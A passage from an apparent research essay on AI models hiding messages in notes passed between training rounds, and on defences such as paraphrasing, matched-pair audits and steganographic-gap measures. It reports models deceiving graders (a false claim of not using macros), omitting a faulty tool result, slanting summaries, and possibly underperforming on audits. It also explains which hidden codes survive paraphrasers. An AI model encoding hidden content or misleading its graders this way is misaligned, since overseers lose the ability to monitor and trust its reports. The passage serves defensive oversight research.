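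The copy trained on the original reasoning performed about as well as the model that wrote it, which suggests that the copies didn't need more training to pick up a code. It's harder to rule out that the paraphraser consistently replaced one pattern with another, such as by turning every numbered list into bullets. A copy could then learn the translated code. The researchers told the paraphraser to follow standard formats and introduced some randomness to make this less likely, but they accepted the concern.

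Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also closely related to the model under test, and a paraphrase preserves any signal in the choice of reasoning steps. Most importantly for notes, the tested model had ample room to write and no reason to conceal its working, so it had little use for a code. A note, however, has to fit a length limit and serve a reader who sees nothing else.

The same design would work for notes. Developers could train one copy of a model on successful notes and another on paraphrases of those notes, then compare how far each copy gets over a chain of rounds.

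### Unreadable text and hidden text

Some reasoning models have produced text that people cannot follow. In a 2025 experiment, DeepSeek's R1 answered difficult science questions, and GPT-4o graded how hard its reasoning was to read, with higher grades meaning less readable. The average grade was 4.3, but by the published figures about 29 per cent of the samples scored 7 or more, including some that were complete gibberish. The result suggested that training on outcomes could lead a model away from human language.

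Much of R1's gibberish probably arose because the company hosting the model had set it up badly, and not because gibberish was a better way to think. When another researcher repeated the experiment with the same code and questions through a different hosting company, the average illegibility score fell to 2.3, and no sample scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40 per cent to 29 per cent. In the original data, 42 of the 60 least readable samples had ended in a wrong answer.

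The researcher who ran the original experiment found this convincing, but pointed out that unreadable reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help more. Other results in the same paper suggested that models made some use of the unreadable reasoning. Auditors should therefore check that the software is running the model properly before treating garbled notes as evidence of a code.

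Unreadable text is a different problem from a hidden message. An overseer can tell when a note is unreadable, and can reject it or ask for another. The slanted loan summaries were more troublesome because they read like competent summaries, so rejecting every unreadable note would not have caught any of them.

Invented jargon falls between plain language and hidden messages. If a model starts calling a recurring fault "the blue case" and its successors keep the term, a new overseer wouldn't understand it. But the overseer could ask what it means, look up where it first appeared and test whether the explanation fits later uses. Over many rounds, the definition might drop out of the notes while the term stays in use. Including a glossary with the notes would be a simple precaution, although it would take up some of the space available for them.

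### Text trained for a machine reader

Anthropic has trained a system in which one network writes text purely so that another can use it, and then checked the text for hidden encoding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to translate a model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, into words. They start with two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives the internal state h and writes a description z of under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

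‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt.

This formula does not require z to make sense to a person. The setup is close to a controlled experiment on notes written under outcome reward, in which the writer and reader start as copies of one model and train together.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of the variation in h that the reconstructor recovers. They first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the share reached 0.3 to 0.4. The main training, which used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

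To look for hidden encoding, the researchers changed the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made it only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Translation replaces nearly every word, so it should have made the reconstruction much worse if much of the information had been in the English wording.

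Two other changes, removing contradictory claims and cutting each description to two or three sentences, did more damage. The damage may also have grown late in training. But both changes remove visible content, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not regard the damage as clear evidence of a code. They conclude that there is little evidence of steganography in their systems.

That is reassuring, because the training directly rewarded anything the reconstructor could use. Part of the reason may be that no overseer penalised the verbaliser for stating things openly, so hiding them would have brought no extra reward. The verbaliser also started with readable summaries, so the easiest way to improve them was probably to describe things better. And training gave it much less guidance than CycleGAN's map-writing network received.

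The starting point seems to have mattered a great deal. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Even in the successful runs, writing quality declined steadily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead to steganography, though they have not seen it happen. An iterated scheme that trains its notes for hundreds of rounds might do that much training, so a check that finds no hidden messages in an early round may not hold for later ones.

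The descriptions also contained many false statements. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records might name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims to see which ones the reconstructor relied on. The pattern was noisy, but true claims mattered most, and false claims on a related subject mattered more than unrelated ones, apparently because they can still convey the right theme.

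Notes could pass information this way even if no one intended a signal, and a check on wording would miss it. Suppose a note cites a test that never took place, and the next round correctly infers from it that memory use is the main risk. A paraphraser would preserve the false claim and its effect. An overseer would find the problem only by checking the note's facts, and would probably attribute it to carelessness.

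### Work that leaves no trace in the text

Natural language autoencoders have also shown that models consider things they do not write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of cases. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned it in writing.

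In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions of its internal state suggested that it meant the line to mislead whoever graded the work, but its written output did not mention this intent. These descriptions often get details wrong, so they are better used as leads than as proof.

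A separate method also supports a third example. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. Both methods indicated that it had worked out the answer before the tool replied and then relied on its own result. A note saying "the answer is 491" would be true and look complete, but it would omit the tool's fault, which the next round would need to know about.

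Models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models solve more and more hard problems with no visible reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The Institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, the ability may keep growing regardless of how developers reward notes.

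A model that does more of its reasoning internally has fewer intermediate steps to pass on, so its notes may contain conclusions that an overseer cannot trace. Stronger internal reasoning might also make real codes easier to use, because it could ease the burden that Schulz and colleagues blamed for the failure of hidden reasoning. Negative results from older models may therefore not hold for newer ones.

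Asking for the missing steps only partly solves the problem. The model in the next round has only the note, and even the model that wrote it could only explain its conclusion afterwards, in a way that might not match how it reached that conclusion.

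## Tests of paraphrasing as a defence

A writer can hide a message in a note's wording only if the next round sees that wording. Paraphrasing removes it in four steps.

1. The writer finishes its round and produces a note.
2. A paraphraser, which developers trust more than the writer, restates the note in its own words.
3. The next round starts from the restated note and never sees the original.
4. Software files the original for human auditors and keeps it out of later training data.

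If this works, the reader learns that a test failed on large inputs but not which of two possible openings the writer chose.

### What rewriting can and cannot remove

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows how far this can go. Let S be the secret, N the original note and R the rewritten one. The paraphraser works only from N, so R reveals nothing further about S to someone who already has N. The information that the two texts give together can be added up in either order:

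I(S; N) + I(S; R | N) = I(S; R) + I(S; N | R).

The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; N).

Rewriting therefore cannot add payload, even if the paraphraser is bad or is set up to help the writer, because the paraphraser has never seen the secret.

The same reasoning shows what stays in the note. Let M be the note's visible meaning. If the rewrite is faithful, a reader can work out M from R, and so

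I(S; M) ≤ I(S; R) ≤ I(S; N).

Suppose a writer hides two unrelated bits in a note, one in its opening phrase and the other in which of two untested leads it recommends. A perfect paraphraser removes the first bit by rewording the opening, but the second remains, even if the note is paraphrased again. Removing it would require changing the recommendation, and the paraphrase would then no longer be faithful.

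The inequality fails if the paraphraser has another source for the secret. For example, if developers show it the writer's full working text for context, it could add something the writer left out. The inequality also counts information whether or not a reader can use it. A rewrite can make hidden content easier to use, as Anwar and colleagues showed by training a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap.

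### The founding measurement

Roger and Greenblatt made the first careful measurement of how much hidden information paraphrasing removes. They began by showing that a model could benefit from a code at all. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered political questions from imaginary users, and its training examples gave the answer each user would like to hear. The model had to infer each user's politics from their year of birth, their age at a certain presidential election and whether they liked the winner, so it had to work out which election it was.

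When the model had to answer at once, it matched the user's views 54 per cent of the time. Roger and Greenblatt then trained it to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each a code for one election. It then matched the user's views 80 per cent of the time, although a reader would have seen no reasoning about politics. Beginning with a random sentence from the same list didn't help, so the benefit came from the code and not from the extra words. Even with 2,000 worked examples to learn from, the model failed to use the code accurately in two of the six training runs.

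To test paraphrasing itself, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random bits in a model's answers. Some adapted watermarking, which marks text as machine-written by slightly shifting the model's choice of words. Others prompted a model to hide the message. The encoder and decoder used a method set in advance and could take as many steps as they needed. Roger and Greenblatt wanted these methods to be stronger than any a model of the time could manage alone, so that the results would be conservative.

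In each trial, the encoder hid a message of n bits in an answer, the paraphraser rewrote the answer, and the decoder tried to recover the message. If f is the share of messages that arrived whole, the estimated payload is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

The formula assumes that when decoding fails, every wrong message is equally likely. A 4-bit message has 16 possible values, so a decoder that is right one time in 16 is only guessing, and the formula gives a payload of 0 bits. The payload is about 1 bit if the decoder is right half the time, and 4 bits if it is always right. The estimate can be too low because it counts a message with one wrong bit as a complete loss, but two other ways of estimating the payload gave similar results.

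Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase answers, in most cases from the stronger GPT-4, and compared two sets of instructions. The plain version told the paraphraser to keep the meaning of the answer. The context-aware version also included the question and told the paraphraser to keep only what was relevant to it. The context-aware version removed considerably more of the hidden message, especially when the message was in a detail unrelated to the question.

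Paraphrasing almost always reduced the payload to less than 2 bits per answer, which gives the paper's main result of at most about 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the encoding methods that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. The 3-bit figure is the highest among the methods tested, and a better method might exceed it.

On mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites of GPT-4's answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers. The rewrites also did better than answers in which GPT-3.5 Turbo saw GPT-4's final result and wrote new reasoning for it, so they evidently preserved something useful from the original reasoning. On general requests, rewriting lowered performance by 8 per cent even when the answers contained no hidden message. At 2023 prices, the paraphraser added about 5 per cent to the cost of running GPT-4 but made each answer take about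 50 per cent longer.

### Text that a paraphraser dare not change

Some of the hidden bits survived because the paraphraser couldn't determine whether a detail mattered. For example, a cautious paraphraser will keep an unfamiliar acronym in case it is real. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that if the paraphraser and the decoder each detect an n-bit message a fraction q of the time, independently of each other, about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits.

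They also penalised answers that looked suspicious to another model. This ruled out the most blatant messages, but a more careful version of the acronym method still passed about 2 bits per answer without a penalty.

A paraphraser can also detect a possible hidden message but be unable to remove it. It might flag a large prime number in cryptographic code but be unable to produce another. It might flag the order of two function calls but be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. Both cases would be common in notes about programming, but the tests used neither code nor long technical documents.

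The tests also covered only one handover. They suggest how much could get past a paraphraser between two rounds, but a writer would have many more chances over many rounds to find details that the paraphraser doesn't change.

### What later tests found

Zhou and May's *Conceptual Steganography* is the clearest challenge to the idea that changing the words is enough. In their tests, patterns of reasoning survived a strong paraphraser better than keywords did. They then described the pattern to the paraphraser and told it to flatten that pattern while preserving everything else.

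On a set of difficult science questions, 89 to 99 per cent of messages arrived whole across three models with the standard paraphraser. The informed paraphraser reduced this to 20 to 41 per cent, a drop of 58 to 72 percentage points. The messages averaged between 4 and 5 bits. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, the payload fell from roughly 4 bits per text to less than 1.

An auditor would have to suspect the right pattern before giving this instruction. Zhou and May tested the informed paraphraser on only one pattern and one set of questions. Removing a pattern of reasoning may also do more harm than changing words, because some patterns help models reach correct answers.

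The choice of paraphraser strongly affected how many messages arrived intact. In the main tests, one model wrote, rewrote and decoded each text. When Zhou and May used a different model to rewrite the mathematics texts, the share of intact messages rose by 29 percentage points for one writer model and fell by 38 for another. Replacing the decoder had a much smaller effect. Developers would therefore have to test a paraphraser with their own writer model, since a good result with one pair of models is weak evidence that another pair will do as well.

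Schulz and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, but their results suggest that hidden reasoning would survive it if the information were held in an answer's content rather than its formatting. Most of their codes used formatting such as spacing or bold type, which a rewrite would remove, and models rarely learned to reason in them. The exception was the packing puzzle, where arbitrary choices in the answer held the information. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden value over 24 steps on that puzzle and got the final value right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer directly.

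A faithful paraphraser would preserve those choices, because changing them would change the answer. It would therefore remove the kind of hidden reasoning that is hard for models and keep the kind that is easy. Schulz and colleagues warn that the records of working AI systems are full of arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in code. Software could replace some of these names with standard ones before paraphrasing.

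Researchers also use paraphrasing to test for encoded reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a score for how well a model's reasoning tolerates paraphrasing. A model trained to encode its reasoning had a negative score under every paraphrasing setting tested. The comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original and paraphrased reasoning used the same idea and found almost no difference. A drop in performance after paraphrasing is weaker evidence of a code than it looks because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, the paraphraser may have dropped a legitimate step or produced text that is harder to learn from for some unrelated reason.

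### A faithful rewrite that still gives away the secret

The loan experiment shows the problem in a realistic note, where tone conveyed the applicant's nationality. In the two summaries that Farquhar and colleagues published, checking the English applicant's job history "would be prudent", while the Welsh applicant's job is described as stable.

A shorter invented case shows what a rewrite does to the secret. A nurse earns $42,000 a year, spends $39,500 and wants to borrow $4,000. The file has no credit history. The writer has learned to favour Welsh applicants, and half of all applicants are Welsh.

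| Applicant | Writer's note | Faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | Income covers all expenses, with $2,500 left over. The loan is under a tenth of her salary, and nursing is secure work. | She earns $2,500 more than she spends. Her job as a nurse is stable, and she is asking for less than 10 per cent of her pay. |
| English | Expenses use up all but $2,500 of her income. The loan is $1,500 more than that, and there is no credit history. | After expenses she has $2,500 left, which is $1,500 less than she wants to borrow. Her file shows no credit history. |

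Every statement in the table is true, and each rewrite changes most of the words while keeping every claim. Yet anyone deciding on the loan would still view the Welsh applicant more favourably. If the writer always slants its notes this way, the payload is 1 bit both before and after the rewrite, because the signal is in the choice of facts, which is part of the meaning M.

Showing the paraphraser the question wouldn't help here, because it would be told to keep what is relevant to a loan decision, and a secure job and a missing credit history are both relevant. The reader also wouldn't need a key to interpret the summaries. In Anwar and colleagues' version of the loan experiment, a model without the special training predicted the decision from the summaries about 88 per cent of the time, as often as the trained model did.

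A stricter paraphraser could replace judgements with figures, writing "income $42,000, expenses $39,500" for both applicants. It still couldn't add the Welsh applicant's credit history, which the writer left out of the note. To restore it, the paraphraser would need the original application with the nationality removed. It could then fill in the same form for both applicants, and the two notes would be identical.

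By that point the paraphraser is doing the writer's job. This is reasonable for a loan application, where a weak model can find all the facts. It is much less practical after a day of research, when the writer's main contribution is often its judgement about which facts matter.

### Errors that build up

A paraphraser also makes accidental errors, and an iterated scheme creates many opportunities for them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a claim in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. In one of their examples, a radiology report listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest scan. A small Qwen model rewrote the report to say that lung disease was the explanation.

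In one test, five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. People agree only weakly about such comparisons, but the judge was closer to the average human view than a typical person was. A single paraphrase changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38 per cent of the medical ones, depending on the model. Most models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it.

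Belem and colleagues then had each model rewrite its own output five times. Most of the change in scientific sentences came with the first rewrite, while the change in medical sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. The medical sentences contained about three times as many cautious words as the scientific ones, so there may have been more for the models to remove.

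Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same level of certainty reduced the share of scientific paraphrases that altered the original only from 51 to 40 per cent. The remaining errors overstated certainty about as often as they understated it. Larger models were not consistently better.

In an iterated scheme, "the memory limit may be the cause" could become "the memory limit is the cause" within a few rounds, and there would be no reason to test it in later rounds. The risk per claim may be smaller in whole notes than in single sentences. When Belem and colleagues used complete documents, 15 to 25 per cent of claims from academic abstracts changed in certainty, but only 2 to 5 per cent of claims from radiology reports did. Their chains consisted only of rewriting, whereas each round of a real scheme includes new work that may correct an earlier mistake. However,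 the writer also restates old findings, so a claim could be rewritten twice per round.

Translating a note into another language and back would change its wording more than an ordinary paraphrase. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) examined chains of such translations and found that information becomes distorted as a model keeps processing its own output. The distortion depended partly on how closely the intermediate language resembled the original and how common it was in the model's training data.

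Some of this damage is avoidable. A scheme with an accumulating notebook can paraphrase each entry only once. Numbers, file names and quoted error messages can bypass the paraphraser if software checks them against the source. The writer can record its certainty in a separate field with a few fixed levels, although it could then use that field to carry hidden messages too.

### During training, or only in use

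Developers can run the paraphraser while the writer is training, or add it only when they deploy the finished system. Schulz (2025) sets out the case for each in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*.

Training with a paraphraser rewards the writer for keeping its notes readable. If the notes drift into private jargon, the paraphraser will distort their meaning, the next round will do worse, and the writer will lose reward. But the writer can also adapt to the paraphraser. In Mathew and colleagues' cover-letter study, models still learned to pass hidden messages through a paraphraser when the training pressure was strong enough.

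The data-processing argument suggests what form this adaptation would take. Suppose the paraphraser picks opening phrases at random. A writer's habit of using "failed" to mean yes then has no effect on the reader, so outcome reward doesn't strengthen it. But training does reinforce a habit of recommending the sorting step to mean yes, because the recommendation still reaches the reader. Rewriting during training may therefore move hidden content from the wording into the claims themselves, which auditors can read but any faithful paraphraser will preserve.

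Paraphrasing the notes only when the system is in use, and not during training, avoids teaching the writer how to get past the paraphraser. Schulz argues that if the system works as well with the paraphraser as without it, developers can have some confidence that it isn't relying on a code in the wording. If training without a paraphraser produces a code, Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and using a very different one afterwards, in the hope that a code suited to the first will not survive the second.

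This separation is harder to maintain in an iterated scheme, where notes written in use may become training data. Roger and Greenblatt assume that developers can prepare the paraphraser after they finish training the writer, so the writer has no chance to adapt to it. When each round trains a new writer, this advantage lasts only one round, because a writer trained on the results of earlier rewritten notes could adapt to the paraphraser that rewrote them. Changing the paraphraser between rounds would make this harder, provided developers test each new one.

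Whether paraphrasing works also depends on the design of the training. Schulz describes a design suggested by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in which one model reasons, a frozen paraphraser produces several versions of the reasoning, and another model answers after seeing only one version. The paraphraser must be frozen because, if it were also rewarded for the final answer, training would push it, like the other two models, to preserve anything useful, hidden or not.

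Developers should also stop the training algorithm from tracing errors back through the text, as it did through CycleGAN's maps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues make this a condition for counting text as a readable checkpoint in a model's computation in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They expect such training to cause changes that mean nothing to people, much more than reinforcement learning does. A paraphraser that outputs ordinary words meets the condition, but one that passes on lists of numbers for speed might not.

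### Choosing a model to do the rewriting

Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden message, since one that could read it might preserve it. But amplification makes the writer stronger each round, so if developers keep the same trusted paraphraser, it will understand less and less of what it rewrites. It will then either lose useful detail or copy difficult passages almost word for word, along with anything hidden in them.

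A paraphraser closely related to the model that wrote the notes would understand them better but might also share its codes. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and then gave the text to other models. Models based on GPT-4.1 extracted more from it than models based on the newer GPT-5 did, perhaps because they shared an origin with the model that wrote it. A related paraphraser might treat such content as part of the meaning and keep it in the rewritten note.

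The paraphraser could also add its own traits to the notes, as Gisler and colleagues' dolphin-loving model did. By the data-processing inequality, paraphrasing cannot add information about the writer's secret, but it can still add information about the paraphraser. A paraphraser from a different family than the next model is therefore safer for rewriting training data.

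## Auditing notes by human reading and by tests of their effect

A paraphraser can remove hidden content without anyone learning that it was there. An auditor tries to detect hidden content by reading the notes or by testing how they affect the next round.

### What people notice

Few researchers have measured how often people can detect hidden messages in text. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, gave three people a mixture of 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 without. They judged correctly 46.6 to 50.6 per cent of the time, depending on which language model had written the texts, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

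This was the hardest case for human readers, because the code did not change the model's word probabilities at all, so nobody without the key could have done better than chance. A wording habit that a model learns in training would probably leave more traces, though people might still miss them. Yan and Murawaki say that statistical classifiers already outperform people at this kind of task because they can combine many faint cues.

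Older studies measured instead whether text with a hidden message seems natural. Shen, Ji and Han (2020), in *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding*, showed crowd workers the first three sentences of 100 news articles, each followed by a possible fourth. The workers accepted the real sentence 67 per cent of the time and a machine-written one with a hidden message 51 per cent of the time. They mostly rejected sentences for factual errors, so the difference doesn't show that they noticed the hidden messages.

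Judgements of this kind also depend on length. In *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021), people who rated texts for naturalness strongly favoured shorter ones. A length limit might therefore make notes look more natural to a reader without making them safer.

A person reading a note can spot garbled text, invented jargon and irrelevant details, such as the pizza chain that stayed in MemAgent's memory. They will also see what a model states openly, as when Composer reported that it had rewritten part of the user's program. An auditor with the record of the round's work can check the note's claims against it, which the people in these studies could not do. It may help to ask, for each sentence, how removing it would change the next round.

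A slant is much harder to see. Each of the loan summaries seems sensible on its own, so a reader may notice the slant only in the side-by-side comparison that Farquhar described.

### Changing only the secret

Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, deliberately showed their judges one text at a time. They reasoned that a real observer would not have two continuations of the same paragraph to compare. An auditor of a language model is better placed, because software can run the writer again with one detail changed:

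1. The auditor makes two copies of the writer's input that differ only in the suspected secret.
2. The writer produces a note from each copy.
3. The auditor repeats this for many tasks and checks whether the wording shifts in the same direction each time.

Suppose the writer of the example note, which opens with either "failed" or "broke", has only a weak code for the yes-or-no answer, using "failed" 55 per cent of the time for yes and 45 per cent for no. In about half of the pairs, both notes open with the same word and give no information about the answer. In the other half, "failed" goes with yes about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no code.

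The table shows how many pairs an auditor needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the code, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| How often the writer follows the code | Payload per note (bits) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 100 |
| 55% | 0.007 | about 390 |
| 52% | 0.001 | about 2,450 |

These figures assume that the auditor already knows to look at the opening words. An auditor who checks 1,000 features of the wording at the same 5 per cent risk should expect about 50 false alarms. Correcting for this raises the number of pairs needed for the 55 per cent code from about 390 to about 1,200. The auditor could instead train a classifier on half of the pairs to predict the secret from the note, then test it on the other half. This could also detect a slant that nobody had thought to describe.

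Pairs are most useful when notes vary a lot for innocent reasons. Suppose software scores the tone of loan summaries from 0 to 100, and a slant adds 4 points for Welsh applicants. Scores typically vary by 15 points from one application to another, and by 5 points when the writer summarises the same application again. An auditor would need about 490 summaries to detect the slant by comparing unrelated applications. With matched pairs, 50 would be enough, because the differences between applications cancel out.

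The method works only if the auditor suspects the right secret and can change it. If training made the writer prefer one supplier, the preference is in the writer's weights, so both notes in a pair will reflect it. The auditor would have to compare them with notes from another model, or from a version of the writer saved before the preference appeared.

The secret must also be something that shouldn't affect the note. Nationality should make no difference to a loan summary, for example, so any consistent shift is a warning sign. A failed test, however, should change a progress report, so the auditor would have to separate the legitimate change from any hidden one.

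Rerunning a whole round for each note can take a lot of compute. Auditors can instead keep the record of the round, change the secret wherever it appears, and have the writer produce only a new note. This shorter test may miss cases where the secret influenced the work itself, such as which leads the writer followed.

### What a note is worth to different readers

An auditor can also look for hidden content by testing how it affects the note's readers. Anwar and colleagues base their measure on usable information, which is how much a text improves the decisions of a particular kind of reader. For example, an encrypted report contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can use none of it.

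The auditor first chooses a question with a known answer Y and a way of scoring responses, such as accuracy. Let X be what every reader already has, and Z the note. The best average score that readers of kind V can reach is U_V(Y | X) without the note and U_V(Y | X, Z) with it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus that of the sentinel, who doesn't know the code:

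Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

If a note raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60, the receiver gains 30 points and the sentinel gains 10, a gap of 20 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.67, so two-thirds of the receiver's gain is unavailable to the sentinel.

Traditional detection compares suspicious text with a sample of innocent text. This is circular for notes written by models, because someone must first establish which notes are innocent. Normal wording also varies between models, so innocent notes from one may be a poor baseline for another. Measuring the gap avoids this problem because it compares two readers of the same note. It can reveal even a perfectly secure code, because the hidden message matters only if the receiver acts on it.

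The gap also depends on how useful a message is, not how long it is, so it is a good complement to counting bits. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, while a long message produces none if it has no bearing on the audit question.

### Testing the measure

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap mostly on codes they had planted themselves. In one experiment, they trained three versions of a small Qwen model to track coin flips. One version reasoned plainly, one used a code word for each side of the coin, and one used two code words for each side. The normalised gap was close to zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same version, and 0.92 when the receiver was the version with four code words and the sentinel was the plain version.

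In each of two other pairings, the sentinel lacked two of the receiver's code words, yet the gap was 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other. Counting the unfamiliar terms in a note is evidently a poor way to estimate how much it hides. Giving the sentinel more time to think narrowed the gap and helped it work out the code words more often. An auditor should therefore let a trusted model reason at length before concluding that it can't read a note.

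The result depends heavily on the audit question. Anwar and colleagues encoded a model's reasoning on mathematics and science problems with a simple cipher that changed letters but left numbers readable. When the sentinel had to answer the problem, the gap stayed close to zero because the numbers were enough to solve it. They also inserted remarks about being evaluated into some of the texts. When the sentinel had to detect those remarks, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more of the words.

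The obvious way to audit a note is to check whether a trusted model can finish the task from it. The cipher experiment shows that a note can pass this audit and still hide something else. Auditors would also need to ask questions about what they fear, such as which supplier the next round will choose or whether it will skip a safety check.

### A paraphraser that exposes the code

Rewriting a note can close the gap by destroying the hidden content, so that the receiver can no longer use it, or by putting it into plain words, so that the sentinel can use it too. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to put the hidden content of the coin-flip texts into plain words. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. They trained a second paraphraser only to preserve performance and the receiver's answers.

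Only the paraphraser rewarded for a small gap greatly increased what the sentinel could use while preserving what the receiver could use, and it nearly eliminated the gap. For an auditor this is better than deletion, because people can then read the hidden content.

The training needs a receiver that has the code, a sentinel that doesn't, and an audit question with known answers. To set this up, developers would already need a good idea of what might be hidden in the notes. The coin-flip code also had only four words, so the result is a demonstration on a very simple case.

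### Six planted codes, and a slant that produced no gap

Anwar and colleagues also planted six codes for nationality in loan summaries. Two used formatting, two used wording or sentence structure, and two used meaning, for example by interpreting the same job favourably or unfavourably. The receiver decoded all six perfectly. The researchers trained a sentinel to make loan decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, and the gaps ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points.

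Paraphrasing was a much less reliable test. The milder of two paraphrasers fully removed only one of the six codes. The more aggressive one weakened the four codes hidden in formatting and wording, but it also damaged relevant facts in about 16 per cent of summaries. In one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the codes hidden in the meaning of the text.

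The sentinel's accuracy fell to 48 per cent with the code that used capital letters in headings, partly because the summaries were longer and more cautious than those it had trained on. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65 per cent. An unfamiliar writer's style could cause a model the same trouble even when the notes contain no code.

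The results differed when reinforcement learning produced the slant. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on a version of the loan experiment, rewarding a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative one for English applicants. The base model, without this training, predicted the loan decisions from the summaries just as well as the trained model, so there was no positive gap. Neither model could identify an applicant's nationality from the summary, and their accuracies were 44 and 46 per cent.

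By their definition, these summaries are therefore not steganographic. But the slant still changes the decision, and an auditor who relied on the gap alone would miss it. Matched pairs would be the better test here because they show whether nationality affects the note, regardless of who can decode it.

A slanted interpretation produced a gap among the planted codes but not here, probably because the sentinels differed. A sentinel trained on ordinary summaries had learned to rely on the financial facts, whereas an untrained model followed the tone.

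### When there is no gap to find

A gap of zero may mean that neither reader can decode the note. This is a particular problem in iterated training, because the intended reader may not exist yet. The model that learns to respond to a habit of wording in the round 5 note might not finish training until round 6. An auditor who tests the note in round 5 may therefore find no model that benefits from the hidden part. Developers would have to keep the note and test it again on the later model.

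A gap of zero can also mean that both readers can decode the hidden message. In the picture experiment that Clubic reported, GPT-6 Astra recovered more of Claude Fable 5.1's messages than a fresh session of Fable did. With Astra as the sentinel, the gap would have been negative, even though every picture contained a message. An auditor should therefore also ask the trusted model to report any hidden content it finds.

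Some messages become useful only when the reader learns something else. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Suppose a note secretly encodes whether the right answer matches a coin flip that the auditor hasn't seen. The hidden bit is useless on its own, because a match is equally likely whether the answer is yes or no. But a receiver who later sees the coin flip can work out the answer. In a chain of notes, the missing piece could be a date, a file or a result from a later round.

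They also prove that for any finite list of audit questions, some hidden payload escapes all of them. But that payload can't help with any question on the list, so adding questions leaves less room for hidden content. Auditors could build the list from specific harms they want to prevent.

A model that recognises an audit might deliberately do badly to make the gap look smaller. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in an ordinary test, because the receiver would have to match the sentinel's ability. A receiver that ignored the note entirely would look suspicious. Auditors could use several sentinels and keep the sentinels' identities secret.

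A gap can also appear when nothing is hidden, because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. In amplification, this becomes more likely with each round unless the trusted model improves too. If the gap persists with several capable sentinels, a code becomes a more likely explanation.

Some hidden signals are harmless and have nothing to do with the next round's work. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* describes watermarks from Google and Anthropic that outsiders can't spot but anyone with the secret key can easily see. A watermark produces a gap only if the audit is about where the text came from, so auditors don't need to investigate every statistical oddity in a model's wording.

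### Replacing the reader or the note

Two practical tests follow from the same idea. The auditor can have a different model or a person continue from the note, or can have a person rewrite the note, keeping its content, and give that version to the usual reader.

Either test alone is hard to interpret. A different reader may do worse because it is less skilled, and a reader given a replacement note may do worse because the note's author left out something useful. Combining the two tests makes the results easier to interpret. The invented figures below show how often each reader finishes the task.

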